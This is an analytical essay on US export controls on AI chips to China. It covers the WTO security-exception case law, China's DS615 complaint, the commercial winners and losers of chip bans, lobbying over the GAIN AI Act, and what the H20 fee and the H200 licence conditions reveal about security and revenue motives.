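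No panel of trade judges ruled on Article XXI for the next seventy years. The first ruling came in *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019), a case about Russian limits on goods travelling from Ukraine through Russia to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Russia argued that the panel had no power to review its reasons. The US, taking part as a third party, largely agreed, while China wanted the panel to review them with "extreme caution".

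The panel rejected the fully self-judging reading and divided the work between itself and the government. Kim (2025), in *Chip Security*, traces the resulting tests:

1. The panel decides for itself whether one of the listed situations exists. A government cannot create an emergency by declaring one.
2. The government defines its own essential security interests, but it must do so in good faith. These interests concern the basic functions of a state, such as protecting its territory and people from external threats. Relabelling a trade interest as a security interest is bad faith.
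3. The measure must have a plausible connection with those interests. *The Russia – Traffic in Transit Panel Report* (2019) gives the panel's formula: measures must be "not implausible as measures protective of these interests".

The government also has to explain more when the situation is further from armed conflict. Russia explained very little, and at one point described the emergency only hypothetically, but that was enough because its conflict with Ukraine was well known.

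The minimum plausibility test is easy to pass. A panel applying it would not ask how much delay a control causes, what it costs or whether a milder measure would be enough. Only one measure in the main rulings has failed the test, as the table shows.

| Ruling | Measure | Did the panel find an emergency? | Outcome of the security defence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Russia – Traffic in Transit*, 2019 | Limits on Ukrainian goods crossing Russia | Yes: armed conflict with Ukraine | Succeeded |
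| *Saudi Arabia – IPRs*, 2020 | Obstacles to Qataris enforcing their rights in Saudi Arabia; failure to prosecute the pirate broadcaster beoutQ | Yes: Saudi Arabia had cut all ties with Qatar | Succeeded for the obstacles, failed for the piracy |
| US steel and aluminium cases, 2022 | Tariffs of 25 per cent on steel and 10 per cent on aluminium | No: world overcapacity was not grave enough | Failed |
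| *US – Origin Marking*, 2022 | Rule that goods from Hong Kong carry the label "China" | No: diplomatic and trade relations continued | Failed |

In the Saudi case, the panel accepted that stopping Qataris from hiring Saudi lawyers could follow from the government's decision to cut ties with Qatar, but it found no link between protecting people from terrorism and letting a pirate channel steal broadcasts, including those of companies from third countries.

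The steel and aluminium tariff cases bear most directly on industrial policy. President Trump imposed the tariffs after the Commerce Department found that imports were weakening the domestic industry and so threatening national security. The relevant US statute requires officials to consider the close relation between the nation's economic welfare and its security. But the panel hearing China's complaint treated the department's findings as a matter of US law. It found no international emergency, only an excess of steel and aluminium on the world market. Third World Network reports that the panels recommended that the US bring the tariffs into line with its obligations.

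A 2023 WTO panel was more sympathetic in a case about China's retaliatory tariffs. It accepted that the welfare of American industry was one aspect of the US finding of a security threat. Kim warns against reading too much into this, because the panel was deciding which WTO rules covered the American tariffs and did not rule on whether the security defence would succeed.

The panel in *US – Origin Marking* set the strictest test for an emergency, requiring a breakdown or near-breakdown in relations between states. The US pointed to the crackdown in Hong Kong, but the panel noted that no WTO member had cut diplomatic or economic ties over it, according to Chaisse and Olaoye (2023) in *United States—Origin Marking Requirement*. They doubt that stronger evidence about events in Hong Kong would have changed the result.

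The US objects that governments must be able to prevent security threats without waiting for a breakdown in international relations. This is a reasonable objection to the emergency clause, and it applies to most technology controls, which aim at a future capability. But the clause on military supplies does not require an emergency, so governments can still restrict some exports in peacetime.

### China's complaint against the chip controls

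China challenged the October 2022 chip rule at the WTO that December (DS615). It argues that the US restricts civilian goods and commercial buyers in order to weaken other countries' technology and keep its own lead. As evidence, it quotes ECRA's words about leadership in science, technology, engineering and manufacturing. It also notes that the US control list has about 2,800 items, some 1,000 more than the international lists. The US replied that it had acted to protect national security and that such issues are "political matters not susceptible to review" at the WTO.

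A panel would probably begin by asking whether the controls breach the ordinary rules, since the panels after *Russia – Traffic in Transit* have mostly taken that order. Jaffe thinks even a breach is uncertain, because no panel has decided whether a security-based export control violates Article I or XI. But the precedents on Article XI favour China. A 1988 panel treated delays of up to three months in Japanese licences for chip exports as an unlawful restriction, and a 1999 panel held that India's discretionary import licensing was a restriction by its nature. If a three-month delay counts as a restriction, a presumption of denial should too. The best American answer comes from a case that China lost over raw materials, in which the panel accepted that a government may use licences to carry out a restriction that one of the exceptions already justifies, provided that officials do not have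 undefined discretion to refuse.

The US would then have little trouble naming an essential security interest and showing that the rule is plausibly connected to it, since chips can help an army and denying them to China could slow its army down. But China could argue that ECRA's leadership clause shows the US relabelling trade interests as security interests, which the 2019 panel condemned. That argument would be weak against the 2022 rule, which BIS justified by citing weapons design and military modernisation. It would be stronger against a measure that officials defended only by the need for American leadership. A WTO panel may therefore treat American leadership as a trade interest, even though ECRA calls it national security.

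The emergency clause would be hard for the US to satisfy. The US and China trade heavily and have full diplomatic relations, so under the Hong Kong precedent their relations have not broken down. Kim reaches this conclusion about American chip subsidies, which are further from military use than export controls, but thinks the panels' approach overlooks a lot. Both countries conduct hostile military exercises and have exchanged threats over Taiwan, which might amount to the "latent armed conflict" that the 2019 panel mentioned. Jaffe also thinks the US would struggle to prove an emergency, and advises it to rely on the clause about supplying a military establishment.

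No panel has interpreted that clause, and scholars disagree about what a government would have to prove:

- Jaffe thinks the US could probably satisfy it, and cites a 2024 Reuters report that the Chinese military had acquired Nvidia chips despite the ban. If the military is buying the chips, restricting them relates to supplying it.
- Kim reads the negotiating history as deferential to the exporting government, which only has to be satisfied about the purpose of the sale.
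- Svetlicinii and Su propose a stricter "purpose test". A government must show that the goods are in fact being traded to supply the military, and that it had reason to believe this when it acted. Potential military use justifies putting an item on a control list, but to refuse a licence, officials need grounds for thinking that the particular shipment is headed for a military user.

The phrase "for the purpose of supplying" supports the purpose test, because a chip that an army could use is not necessarily being supplied to one. But the drafters meant to cover roundabout routes too. The Australian delegate asked about iron ore that would go first to ordinary smelters and eventually to another country's armed forces. The American delegate replied that the clause would apply if the exporting government was satisfied that the purpose was to supply the military, "immediately or ultimately".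 China's policy of military–civil fusion, which encourages private firms to supply the armed forces directly, makes roundabout routes more likely there than elsewhere.

The blanket presumption of denial from 2022 would be hard to defend under the purpose test, because it applied to a Chinese hospital as well as a missile laboratory. The case-by-case review that BIS introduced for the H200 in 2026 would be easier to defend, at least if officials really examine each buyer. The clause also does little to justify controls over surveillance, BIS's other stated reason. Svetlicinii and Su argue that it doesn't cover controls against human rights abuses unless the military commits the abuses.

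In practice the strict reading might matter less than it seems. Paragraph (a) lets the US keep its intelligence secret, so a panel would have to work from public information and might be satisfied by proof that the chips are capable of military use. Svetlicinii and Su expect this and think it would invite abuse of the exception. Jaffe puts the American defence somewhere between likely to succeed and too close to call. That seems right under current law, although an American win on such lenient terms would be weak evidence that the controls work.

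### Appealing into the void

The case had not reached a panel when Jaffe wrote in early 2026, more than three years after China requested consultations. WTO rules generally let a complainant ask for a panel after 60 days, but China had expanded its complaint several times, most recently in January 2025.

China would gain little from a favourable ruling. The losing side can appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has lacked enough members to hear new cases since December 2019 because the US has blocked appointments. While an appeal is pending, WTO members cannot adopt the panel's report, so the loser has no binding duty to comply and the winner cannot get permission to retaliate. Trade lawyers call this appealing into the void. The US did it in January 2023 after losing the steel and aluminium cases and *US – Origin Marking*. Members did adopt the 2019 ruling, three weeks after it came out,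 according to *Russia—Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (Voon, 2020).

WTO members aimed to have a fully working dispute settlement system by 2024 but missed that goal. According to *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception*, a key sticking point in the talks is whether a country's use of Article XXI can be reviewed. China may also be wary of a strict ruling on chips, because it would apply equally to China's own restrictions on drone exports, which it justifies on the ground that buyers could convert the drones to military use.

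The US and China have found it quicker to use export controls against each other. In December 2024 China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the US in response to new American chip controls. In September 2025 the US extended its Entity List restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed ones. It later agreed to suspend the rule for a year in exchange for looser Chinese controls on critical minerals.

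## Working out who gains and who loses

The law seldom makes officials prove a security claim, so people who doubt a control often look at who profits from it. Doing this properly means tracing the effects on each group separately, because the domestic maker of the product, the most obvious suspect, usually loses from an export control.

### Why an export ban differs from a tariff

Suppose an American factory sells a machine for $110 and a foreign factory sells a similar one for $100. If Washington puts a 25 per cent tariff on the foreign machine, its price rises to $125 and American buyers switch to the American factory. Now suppose the American factory makes the better machine and sells it to China. If Washington bans the export, the factory loses the sale and the Chinese customer turns to a Chinese or Japanese maker. The American ban helps the Chinese maker as much as a Chinese ban on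 American machines would.

A chip ban is therefore a poor way to protect American chip designers. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, complained in 2025 that China's $50 billion AI market was "effectively closed to U.S. industry", according to ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). He said this shielded Chinese chipmakers from American competition and made them stronger abroad. Huang has an obvious interest in saying so, but any export ban shields producers in the target country from the exporter's competition. That alone doesn't show that Chinese chipmakers have become stronger.

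If a ban on chip exports protects anyone in America, it protects the firms that use chips. A ban on log exports helps a country's sawmills at the expense of its forest owners, because the mills no longer compete with foreign mills for timber. Similarly, a chip ban can help American cloud companies and AI developers get chips sooner or more cheaply. AI developers may also gain because their Chinese competitors have less compute to train models and serve customers.

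The table lists the usual effects of an American ban on selling AI chips, or the tools for making them, to China.

| Group | How the ban can hurt it | How the ban can help it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| American chip designers | They lose Chinese sales, unless other customers take the same chips | Hardly at all |
| American toolmakers | They lose Chinese factories as customers, often to foreign toolmakers | Hardly at all, unless allies adopt the same ban |
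| American cloud companies | They lose Chinese tenants if the control also covers rented computing | They face less competition for chips |
| American AI developers | They may wait longer for better chips if designers earn less to spend on research | Their Chinese competitors have less compute |
| Other American chip buyers, such as universities | The same risk of slower progress | Shorter waits or lower prices |
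| Foreign firms | Chinese AI developers pay more for worse computing | Chinese chip designers and non-American toolmakers gain customers |
| US Treasury | It collects less tax on chip designers' profits | A ban raises nothing; a charge on licensed sales does |

The Treasury collects the 25 per cent charge on the H200 only if the chips go to China, so its financial interest can conflict with the security rationale for restricting them.

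Nobody seems to have measured well how much American AI developers gain from chip controls. A Chinese developer short of chips may have to turn away customers, and some of them may go to an American company. But several Chinese developers publish their model weights, so a customer in Brazil or Indonesia can run a Chinese model on a local data centre's chips. The controls therefore protect the American company less from those developers than from one that sells access only through its own servers.

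### Whether someone else will buy the chips

Most of these effects depend on whether the maker can sell the banned goods to other customers. Suppose Nvidia can make 100 chips a month and only American and Chinese firms want them. If American firms want 70 and Chinese firms 30, a ban leaves Nvidia with 30 unsold chips, and American buyers gain nothing except perhaps a lower price. If American firms want 130, Nvidia still sells all 100, and the chips that would have gone to China go to American firms. Nvidia loses, at most, whatever extra the Chinese firms would have paid.

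Gregory Allen of CSIS thinks the second case applies. He says in Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports* that demand for Nvidia's chips has exceeded supply since 2022, so any chips sold to China would have left fewer for customers elsewhere. If he is right, the controls cost Nvidia far less than the $50 billion Chinese market suggests.

Some losses are harder to avoid, as with Nvidia's H20, a chip made specifically for China. Nvidia reported a $5.5 billion hit from the April 2025 restriction, according to *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership*, by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that opposes broad chip bans. American firms that could buy faster chips had little reason to take the leftover H20s. A sudden ban on a finished product therefore costs more than a ban announced before production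 starts.

ITIF also argues that losing foreign sales will eventually make American chips weaker, because each new generation is expensive to develop and the American market alone is too small to pay for it. This is plausible for a company that can't find other customers, but it was less plausible for Nvidia while customers were waiting to buy its products.

American toolmakers are more vulnerable because they have strong foreign competitors. Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026), in *The unintended effects of U.S. export controls on the semiconductor supply chain*, combined a record of American controls on China with monthly trade data. American chip exports fell significantly after the controls, while exports of chipmaking equipment from the European Union, Japan and Singapore rose significantly. The results cover only the short term, and Chinese factories might have bought more of this equipment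 anyway, but the pattern is consistent with American controls sending customers to other suppliers.

This gives American toolmakers a reason to want wider controls once they face controls themselves. The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress in 2026, would push allies to restrict their own equipment sales to China. If that provision worked, it would bring a security benefit by slowing China's chip industry and a commercial one by removing an advantage that Dutch and Japanese toolmakers have over American ones.

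### What exporters have lost

The best-known figure for the cost of the Cold War controls is the National Academies' 1987 estimate of $9.3 billion a year. It covered much more than revenue lost on sales to the Soviet bloc. The index published by the National Academies Press also has separate entries for revenue lost on sales among Western countries, administrative costs, jobs, and spending on research and development.

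Kuttner reports in *Industrial Policy in Reverse* that about 90 per cent of applications for individual licences concerned ordinary trade between Western countries. Officials refused only 1 to 2 per cent of all applications, but they took 54 days on average to process one, and 5 per cent took more than 100 days. Japan's trade ministry took two or three days, so a West German customer who needed a computer by the end of the month could order a Japanese one. A large part of the cost therefore probably came from delay and uncertainty, which the government could have reduced without letting anything more go to Moscow.

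Kuttner, a journalist who favoured an active industrial policy, used these facts to argue that the controls were industrial policy in reverse, because one part of the Pentagon was paying to build up an industry that another part was holding back. The Pentagon spent roughly $40 billion a year on research and development, which helped American firms lead in the most advanced products, and the controls restricted those products most. In his account, foreign firms took the lost sales, which weakened the commercial industry on which the Pentagon also relied.

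Kuttner drew on interviews with people from Intel, the US Chamber of Commerce and trade associations for electronics and machine tools, all of whom had reason to want looser controls. More importantly, the argument depends on the target being able to buy a similar product elsewhere. That was often true of personal computers in 1990, but it is much less true of the best AI chips because American firms dominate that market.

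The most careful evidence on recent controls comes from *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), by economists at the Federal Reserve and the University of Massachusetts. They collected by hand the names of 732 Chinese companies, universities and institutes that BIS had put on its Entity List or two similar lists. They used a database of suppliers and customers to find which American firms were selling to a target when BIS listed it, then compared those suppliers with other American firms of similar size in the same industry.

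The return on the suppliers' shares was 2.5 percentage points lower than the market's movement would normally have implied, so a share that would have risen by 1 per cent fell by 1.5 per cent instead. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value, and together they lost $130 billion, which implies about 150 suppliers. Their revenue, profits and employment also fell compared with similar firms, and banks gave them tighter terms on loans.

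The study also found that over the next three years, the suppliers did not replace their lost Chinese customers with new ones at home or in friendly countries. They also dropped some Chinese customers that BIS had not listed, probably because they feared those firms would resell the goods to listed ones. Non-American suppliers of the listed firms earned more. For example, the listed firms bought more machines from ASML, a Dutch company whose equipment prints circuit patterns onto silicon, until the Dutch government restricted those exports several years later under American pressure.

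These findings are good evidence that controls hurt the average supplier, but the $130 billion needs care:

- It is a change in what investors thought the companies were worth, which includes all their expected future profits. It can't be set beside $9.3 billion a year as if both were annual costs.
- It measures what happened when BIS listed particular customers, and the data end at about the time of the first AI chip rule. Many of the suppliers sold goods that were not scarce, so the failure to find new customers may not apply to AI chips.
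- It leaves out any American firms that gained, as well as any security benefit.

In *Collateral Damage*, CSIS described this as the only prominent study to quantify the controls' effect on the American chip industry. Later work is mostly consistent with it. *CTRL+EXP+DEL* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, finds that the share of American exports subject to controls doubled between 2010 and 2024, and that the 2014 controls on Russia reduced affected firms' payrolls and other exports as well as their sales of the controlled goods to Russia. A US-China Business Council survey, described in Seth's *US firms pay price for Trump's China tariffs, export controls, study finds*, provides weaker evidence. Nearly half of the 175 companies that responded said that export controls and sanctions had affected them, but the council's members have a stake in the answer.

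Some large numbers in this debate come from hypothetical scenarios rather than existing controls. For example, a November 2025 ITIF report models American chip firms losing the whole Chinese market, and states that the actual controls are far more limited.

### American satellites after 1999

Critics of export controls often cite commercial satellites as the clearest case of self-inflicted harm. In the 1990s the US government moved communications satellites from the State Department's list of military goods to the Commerce Department's looser system. After allegations that American satellite makers had helped China improve its rockets, Congress moved the satellites back in the defence act for 1999. Exporters again needed State Department approval for each shipment, under the same procedure as for weapons.

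Merton writes that the act was meant to keep satellite technology from China but strengthened European competitors. The American share of the world market for commercial satellites fell from 73 per cent in 1995 to 25 per cent in 2005. The act could plausibly have had this effect because foreign buyers could avoid the American licensing system by ordering from Europe. One European manufacturer sold a satellite with no controlled American parts, so its customers could launch it on Chinese rockets.

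People disagree about how much of the fall the controls caused, but the dates show that they can't account for all of it. The share fell by 48 percentage points over ten years, and the law changed only in the fourth. If the fall was steady, about 19 of the 48 points came before the new controls. European manufacturers had also been improving for years, and a slump in telecommunications after 2000 reduced orders for everyone. The world's operators ordered only a few dozen large satellites in a typical year, so a handful of contracts could change the shares a lot.

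The later recovery also weakens the simple claim that export controls caused the earlier fall in the American share. Merton attributes the share's return to about 50 per cent to policies on commercial space ventures, not to export controls. If other policies could add 25 points, other causes could also account for many of the points lost earlier. The controls very likely cost American manufacturers some sales, but the figures do not show how many. Better evidence would compare American bids for customers who wanted a Chinese launch, or complained about American licences, with bids for customers who did neither.

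American rocket companies may have benefited as well as Europeans, because satellites with American parts could in practice no longer fly on cheap Chinese rockets. The case is a useful warning to look beyond the maker of the restricted product, although it doesn't show that Congress acted to help the rocket companies.

### The GAIN AI Act

In 2025 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, proposed a control that would have openly favoured American chip buyers. They submitted the Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence (GAIN AI) Act as an amendment to the annual defence bill. According to the text in the Congressional Record (2025), Americans were waiting many months for chips while production for certain foreign buyers took up factory capacity.

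The bill would have required a chip designer seeking a licence to sell to China, or to another country on its list, to first offer the chips to Americans on the same terms. American buyers would have had priority and at least 15 business days to respond. The seller would also have had to certify that it had no backlog of American orders, that it could not foresee the export causing one or reducing capacity for Americans, and that it was not giving foreigners better prices. BIS would have had to refuse a licence to any seller that did not provide this certification.

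The amendment's statement of policy mixed the two purposes in an unusually visible way. It called for officials to refuse licences outright for the most powerful chips, those with a TPP of 4,800 or more. For weaker chips, it called for restrictions only while Americans were queuing for the same chips. Once that queue cleared, the weaker chips could go to China regardless of what a Chinese buyer would do with them, even if the threat had grown.

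The main factual dispute became whether there was a queue for chips. Huang had told investors that "everything is sold out", but Nvidia later said the remark referred to rented computing, not chip sales. The company told *National Review* that the bill was "trying to solve a problem that does not exist". Triolo thought months of waiting might be normal for such orders. Brian McGrail of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund replied that Nvidia used the same components and factories for its chips for China as for its chips for Americans, so it could have made more chips for Americans instead.

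Nvidia might have opposed the bill so strongly because it expected the rule to stop real sales. If it was right that no American customer was waiting, the bill should have meant little more than paperwork and a few weeks' delay. But the September wording would have worried an honest seller too, because almost any chip made for export uses some capacity that could have served an American customer, and the bill provided for penalties if a seller misrepresented the facts.

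The U.S. Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), a separate bill that six senators introduced on 6 November, had narrower definitions and two additions that suited large cloud companies. The first would have exempted "trusted" American companies from certain licence requirements when they shipped chips to their own data centres in most other countries. To qualify, a company would have had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States, limit ownership from countries of concern to 10 per cent, and meet security standards. Those standards would also have favoured chips from factories that support the revival of American chip manufacturing, which is industrial policy. The second addition would have exempted from the certificate requirement any chips that a company designs and makes only for its own use, as some cloud companies do.

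Both additions have innocent explanations. An American company that owns and audits a data centre is less likely to let its chips disappear than an unknown reseller, and a company that sells no chips has no customers to put in order. Still, cloud companies would have gained from both, and their lobbying fits that interest:

| Position on the GAIN AI Act | Who took it | Commercial interest |
| --- | --- | --- |
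| For | Microsoft, publicly; Amazon's cloud unit, in private talks with Senate staff | Priority for chips; easier shipments to their own foreign data centres |
| For | Anthropic | More compute for itself and less for Chinese competitors |
| Against | Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association | Foreign sales and freedom to choose customers |
| No position | Google and Meta | Both buy chips in large numbers, so they would have gained priority too |

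The companies' positions are as reported by Transformer and by BusinessWorld's *Amazon, Microsoft back effort to restrict Nvidia's exports to China, WSJ reports*, which relays a newspaper report based on unnamed sources. Nvidia had spent $3.5 million on lobbying in 2025 by mid-November, according to investingLive's *Amazon, Microsoft back bill curbing Nvidia's China chip exports* (2025). That is a small sum to protect access to a market worth $50 billion. Silence from AI companies is harder to interpret. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which supported the bill, said they were afraid to speak because Nvidia could "move you to the back of the line".

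The White House also opposed the bill. David Sacks, the president's adviser on AI, asked Republican senators to drop it, and Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025) reports concern that it would undermine a strategy of flooding world markets with American chips. Independent critics objected to its breadth. In *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness of U.S. AI Chipmakers*, CSIS argued that the bill would restrict even older chips that posed no threat to American security. Whether the H20 is harmless is debatable, because it is very good at running models. But if a chip poses no threat, the only reason left to restrict it is to help American buyers.

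The Senate passed its defence bill in October 2025 with the measure to serve Americans first. The House version had nothing similar, and in December the negotiators left the measure out of the final text, as Transport Topics' *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight* reported. The same idea soon returned in the conditions of the H200 rule.

Banks and his allies then turned to a more direct ban. Their AI Overwatch Act would stop sales to China of chips like Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 the last senator whose approval they needed agreed to add the act to the next defence bill, along with the MATCH Act and a bill on tracking chips. A flat ban costs Nvidia more than a queue does, and the security case for it doesn't depend on whether Americans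 are short of chips.

### Nvidia's case and Anthropic's

Nvidia argues that selling to China is good for American security because customers who build on its chips come to depend on American technology, whereas a ban leaves the market to Huawei, the Chinese electronics company that designs the main rival chips. Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, told senators that America is best served when the world's AI infrastructure uses American technology, and that America should get the most advanced chips first and have more of them than any other country. The second point is close to the aim of the GAIN AI Act, which his company had fought a year earlier, although he did not propose to make that priority a legal duty.

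Nvidia has become more accommodating in other ways. In November 2026 it announced that it had stopped shipping some chips to China, including the H200, and said it would support congressional efforts to set limits. The announcement came shortly before Huang had to answer questions in Congress about smuggled chips, so it is weak evidence of what the company prefers.

Anthropic takes the opposite position. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the US should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China (EconoTimes, *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls*, 2026). Anthropic competes with Chinese AI developers and needs enormous amounts of compute, so it stands to gain if controls hold back those rivals and leave more chips for other buyers. It also risks less by taking this position than some other companies might, because it uses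 Amazon's and Google's chips as well as Nvidia's and is less vulnerable if Nvidia is annoyed.

So each company's security argument favours its own business. That is a reason to check both claims, but it doesn't make either one false. Huang's argument depends on whether Chinese customers would stay with Nvidia once they had a good Chinese alternative, and Amodei's depends on how much the lack of compute delays dangerous capabilities.

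### From gain to motive

At the Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Warren said Huang had for years raised Nvidia's profits "by putting America's national security at risk". The committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, warned that profit must never come before patriotism (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Both senators treated profit as a sign of bad faith. By the same reasoning, Microsoft's support would discredit Warren's own bill.

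Almost every control makes some firm richer, including controls that officials adopt for good security reasons. Firms also lobby for measures that would have passed without their help. Economists call alliances between sincere supporters of a rule and those who profit from it "bootleggers and Baptists", after two groups that both liked laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. The bootleggers made money from the laws, but a list of who profited would not have shown whose support mattered.

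Choices between alternatives are better evidence of motive. If two measures would delay China equally and officials chose the one that gave more to a favoured company, security alone does not explain the choice. Other evidence of an industrial motive would be a restriction that ends once domestic firms are satisfied, as it would have for weaker chips under the GAIN AI Act, or different treatment of two equally dangerous exports because different companies sell them. The best evidence of a company's motives is how it responds to a control that would cost it money. An AI developer that wants strict controls on chips can show that its security argument is sincere by accepting equally strict controls on its own models where the threat is the same.

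Changes between drafts can also help, especially alongside records of meetings. The November version of the GAIN AI Act, which Microsoft and Amazon supported, included an exemption for trusted companies that was not in the September version, so it is reasonable to ask who requested it. The timing alone can't show who did, but emails or notes from the Senate staff who wrote the new text could.

Licence records are usually secret, but Congress can sometimes make them public. On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power under ECRA to publish information about Nvidia's and AMD's applications to sell AI chips to China. Applications show what the companies wanted to sell. Judging the government's motives also requires the reviewing officials' recommendations and any reasons their superiors gave for overruling them.

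## Reading the conditions attached to chip sales to China

A government that allows sales of a restricted chip to China usually attaches conditions, such as a limit on quantity or a check on the buyer. These conditions are often better evidence of its purpose than speeches, because each one requires money or effort from somebody and officials must have thought it worth insisting on.

A reader can ask whether officials would have wanted a condition if they cared only about security, and whether they would have wanted it if they cared only about revenue, market share or bargaining. If both answers are yes, the condition doesn't help distinguish the two purposes, however strict it sounds.

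A condition is usually only partial evidence of a control's purpose. Suppose a reader considers security and revenue equally likely purposes, and thinks officials would impose a certain buyer check nine times out of ten if they were concerned with security but only three times out of ten if they were concerned with revenue. After seeing the check, the reader should consider security three times as likely as revenue, or 75 per cent likely. A missing condition can also be evidence. Officials who feared military use would be expected to ask who the buyer is, so never asking is evidence against a security purpose.

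| Feature | Sensible if only security mattered? | Sensible if only revenue, market share or bargaining mattered? | What it suggests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Performance limit | Yes, if the number comes from a dangerous use | Yes, if the number fits a product that a firm wants to sell | Depends on how officials chose the number |
| End-user checks | Yes | Hardly, since they cost sales | Security, if someone verifies the answers |
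| Volume cap | Yes | Yes, if it protects domestic supply | Depends on what the cap is a percentage of |
| Fee on sales | No, unless it only covers the cost of inspection | Yes | Revenue |
| Priority for domestic buyers | Only for buyers who matter to defence | Yes | Industrial policy |
| Use in trade talks | Only in exchange for a comparable security gain | Yes | Bargaining |
| Published reasons | Yes, naming a harm and a capability | Yes, in general terms | Security, if later decisions follow from the reasons |

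### The 15 per cent arrangement

When the US government restricted the H20 in April 2025, officials told Nvidia that the licence requirement would last indefinitely and addressed the risk of the chips ending up in a Chinese supercomputer, according to Mobile World Live. Nvidia (2025) reported a $4.5 billion charge from the restriction, somewhat less than it had first expected. The officials made a security claim, but a thin one, because they did not say what anyone would use the supercomputer for.

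The restriction lasted about three months, and in August President Trump announced that Nvidia would pay the government 15 per cent of its revenue from H20 sales to China. AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, would pay the same share on its MI308, which the April restriction had also covered. Fortune (2025) reported that Trump had first wanted 20 per cent, and that he called the H20 "obsolete". He spoke openly about the exchange, recalling that he had told Nvidia's chief executive, "I want you to pay us as a country something."

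A payment does not reduce the risk that officials described in April, because the chip, the buyer and the supercomputer are the same whether the Treasury receives 15 per cent or nothing. Fifteen House Democrats made this point in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Linda Sánchez (2025), writing that if the chips posed an unacceptable risk, no percentage of sales could justify it. If the H20 was too old to matter, there was no security reason to require a licence, so the government had nothing to charge for.

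Officials might have changed their minds about the risk first and asked for money separately. CSIS's *Smart Decision or Big Shakedown?* treats security and payment as separate arguments. The Progressive Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, lists some of the questions a security decision would depend on, such as whether the earlier controls had slowed China or sped up Huawei's chip design, and whether other suppliers would replace American ones. Favorable answers might have justified releasing the H20, but they would not have explained the fee.

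The government also put very little of the arrangement in writing. A BIS official told Export Compliance Daily (2025) that the licences did not spell out the payment as a condition. Later in August, Nvidia said in a filing quoted by Capital Brief that it had received licences but had shipped nothing under them. It added that officials had "expressed an expectation" of 15 per cent but had not published a regulation. According to Fortune, the company thought it might ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the next quarter if political problems eased, which would give the government $300 million to $750 million. The licences may have contained security conditions that outsiders never saw, but the part of the deal that became public was the payment.

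### The H200 licence terms

The H200 opening of January 2026 is a better test because BIS published detailed conditions, and they point in different directions.

Of the conditions, the performance limits come closest to being tailored to specific products. A chip qualifies if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. AMD's published speeds give its MI325X a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second. BIS names that chip and the H200 as examples of what the rule covers, so officials seem to have picked the two products and then set the limits just above them. They could still have judged both chips safe to sell, but the rule doesn't identify any military task that becomes possible at a TPP of 21,000.

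The end-user checks look much more like security policy. An exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military or weapons use and describe how the buyer will keep military users from renting them. It must also list the customers in China and seven other places who will use the chips remotely. A buyer that rents out computing may not pass model weights trained on the chips to anyone not disclosed in the licence application, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this would stop a Chinese cloud company from publishing the weights of a model it had trained on H200s. A government interested only in revenue would have no reason to impose these conditions, since they make the chips less attractive to buyers.

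The value of these checks depends on how well BIS verifies the information it receives. Most of that information comes from the Chinese buyer, and although BIS promises to confirm the certifications "using any methods it deems appropriate", the rule does not require inspections in China. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed staff to speed up approvals. A fast review can still be careful, but one would expect such pressure if someone more senior had already decided to allow the sales.

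Exporters must also certify that sales to China will not delay any American order for advanced chips or take factory capacity away from chips meant for American buyers. The certification covers every customer in the United States, so an advertising company gets the same protection as a defence contractor. Protecting all buyers equally fits industrial policy better than security, unless one accepts the broad claim that any American computing power adds to the country's lead.

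Thomas Howell, a trade lawyer writing for CSIS, thinks the worry about capacity is mistaken. Nvidia's newest design, Vera Rubin, uses a different manufacturing process, memory and packaging from the H200, so a factory can't simply switch from one to the other. His argument is good for Vera Rubin but weaker for Blackwell, the generation between them, because TSMC makes Blackwell on a process closely related to the H200's.

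The 50 per cent cap could serve either purpose, but it is looser than it first appears. It is based on all shipments to American customers since the chip went on sale, so China's allowance of H200s, which had been on sale for well over a year, was large from the first day. The allowance does not shrink when American customers move on to better chips. The cap also applies to each product separately, so Chinese companies can buy up to the cap in H200s and again in MI325Xs. If officials had designed the cap around a dangerous use, they would more naturally have limited the total computing power going to China, or to any one buyer.

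### Why the chips go through the United States

TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but under the January rule an exporter gets case-by-case review only for chips shipped to China from the United States. The same chip shipped directly from Taiwan to the same buyer still faces a presumption of denial.

The stated reason for the detour is testing. An independent laboratory headquartered in the US must check a sample from each shipment, in the US, to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter claimed. Independent testing makes sense for security, because a seller could understate what a chip can do. The requirement to test in the US is harder to explain. American officials can inspect or seize a shipment more easily there, but an American laboratory could do the same tests in Taiwan.

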